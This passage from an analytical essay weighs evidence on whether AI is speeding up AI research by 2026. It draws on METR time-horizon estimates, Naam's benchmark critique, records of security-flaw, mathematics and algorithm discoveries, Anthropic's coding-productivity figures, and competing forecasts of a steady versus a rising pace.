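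Long horizons are hard to measure. In January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the others. It also found that the trend shifts somewhat with the mix of tasks. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours.

A time horizon measured on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on how much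 of that research AI could take over.

Naam (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their staff give to AI, and requires 80 percent success instead of METR's usual 50 percent. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the company data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These gaps are 133-fold and 177-fold, but they shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold when he compares the same models on both measures.

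Some of the remaining gap may come from impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of what employees ask for can't be done, even a perfect system couldn't reach 80 percent success, however short the tasks. That would lower the internal horizon but would not explain why, as Naam reports, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. Naam had no comparable figures from Anthropic, so his data don't contradict METR's finding about that company. But they suggest that a tenfold rise in a benchmark horizon brings much less than a tenfold rise in the work people can hand over to AI.

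### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research, the public record of discoveries should eventually show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in that record. They found a sharp acceleration in reports of security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms.

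| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

These counts overstate the gain in security research. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones, and people may have spent much more money looking for flaws. One database recorded 45 percent more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers can take months to exploit a flaw, though, so the second figure may rise to match the first.

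In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main online archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, so Cunningham and Rush also checked established lists of open problems and found three that had been solved with AI in 2026. They called this weak evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and the other results of that autumn have since made the case for an acceleration in mathematics much stronger.

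The result for algorithms matters most for an intelligence explosion, since AI research consists largely of work on algorithms. Cunningham and Rush tracked seven records, including the speed of a commercial optimisation program, the strength of the chess engine Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The rate of improvement did not clearly change in any of them. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of that gain came from AI. AI had made five contributions to the language-model contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

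Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because AI had already beaten earlier records on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One explanation is secrecy. A company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public models help with frontier AI development, so the public record could stay flat while progress inside the companies sped up. Another explanation is that some of these records are already close to the best possible result. The public data therefore don't confirm METR's finding about Anthropic, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

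### Code and productivity

According to Anthropic's figures from May 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers.

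Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity, not quality. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that an eightfold increase in code output still implies that coding agents make researchers at least twice as productive. The table illustrates why for different elasticities of substitution between code and a researcher's other work, assuming that coding took half of the researcher's time before AI.

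| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers cut back on coding, so output rises eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough for the same rise. The overall gain is nearly the same in all three cases and depends much more on the other inputs. When the elasticity is 1, the gain falls to 2 if coding took only a third of the time, or if half of the new code is worthless. These figures are all well below Cotra's tenfold, though they leave out AI's help with choosing experiments and interpreting results.

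Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but they have not kept up with new models. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but feedback from participants made it doubt the results, as it announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

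A trial like this needs developers to do some of their work without AI, which becomes harder as the tools improve. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25 percent overall. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to be sure of using AI on them, the trial will show no benefit. The slowdown of early 2025 is sound evidence about the tools of that time, but poor evidence about those of late 2026.

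### What forecasters expected by now

The speed-up at Anthropic surprised most forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and the AI Futures Project had given the speed-up it later calculated less than a 4 percent chance. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That seems to conflict with an estimate by two people who wrote the scenario that progress was running at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. But they made their estimate in July from a wide range of predictions, and METR's figure concerns one company.

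Forecasts of the time horizon were more accurate, partly by luck. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March after one model had reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR used harder tasks to obtain it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, but this had not happened by November.

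Some evidence also supported the more sceptical forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to score well on tests long before it changed most workplaces, and the gap between benchmark horizons and the tasks inside OpenAI and Google fits that expectation. The doubled pace of progress at a company that uses its own models as soon as they are ready fits it less well.

### A faster rate or a rate that keeps rising

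The forecasting models differ most on whether the pace will now hold steady or keep rising. Suppose an index that had been gaining 10 points a year gains 20 the next year. At least three patterns would produce that result.

| Months since the change | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| A faster, steady pace | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
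| A pace that keeps rising | 0 | 7.5 | 20 | 37.5 | 60 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is an average over about a year, and all three rows give the same average over that period. Repeating the estimate as time passes would distinguish between them. In the first row, average growth since the change falls from 30 points a year at six months to 20 at twelve months and about 17 at eighteen. In the second row, it stays at 20. In the third, it rises from 15 to 20 to 25 over the same three intervals.

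Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic have risen. According to Mowshowitz, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5, a later document gave about 1.7, and including the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. The increase is consistent with a rising pace, but chance could easily explain it, because the estimates are only weeks apart and all lie within METR's confidence interval.

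By contrast, time horizons for public models have moved to a faster rate of growth and stayed there. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, and *METR Time Horizons* had already reported that rate early in 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. In a more formal test on four measures of ability, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which has a mathematical singularity, and checked how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new method can raise the pace once without raising it again. Even if a hyperbola fits best, a finite stretch of data can't establish a singularity, as Ord warns.

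The growth rate of a total can also keep rising when none of its parts is accelerating. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the example of revenue at leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate approached tenfold, where it would have levelled off. An average over many skills could accelerate in the same way if the fastest-improving skills came to count for more of it.

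A feedback loop that had only just become strong enough to sustain itself would bend an index too slightly for anyone to notice in a year or two, so the absence of a visible bend does not rule one out. The effect is also delayed, because a model that helps researchers today affects the scores only when they release the system it helped them build. A slowdown in hiring or chip supply could hide the change for even longer.

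Companies could test the feedback loop more directly by giving some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute, and comparing how quickly each group improves the company's algorithms. Repeating this with each new model could show whether AI's contribution was growing fast enough to sustain the acceleration without more staff or chips. The public figures aren't enough to calculate this, and Anthropic redacted the internal measures that might help.
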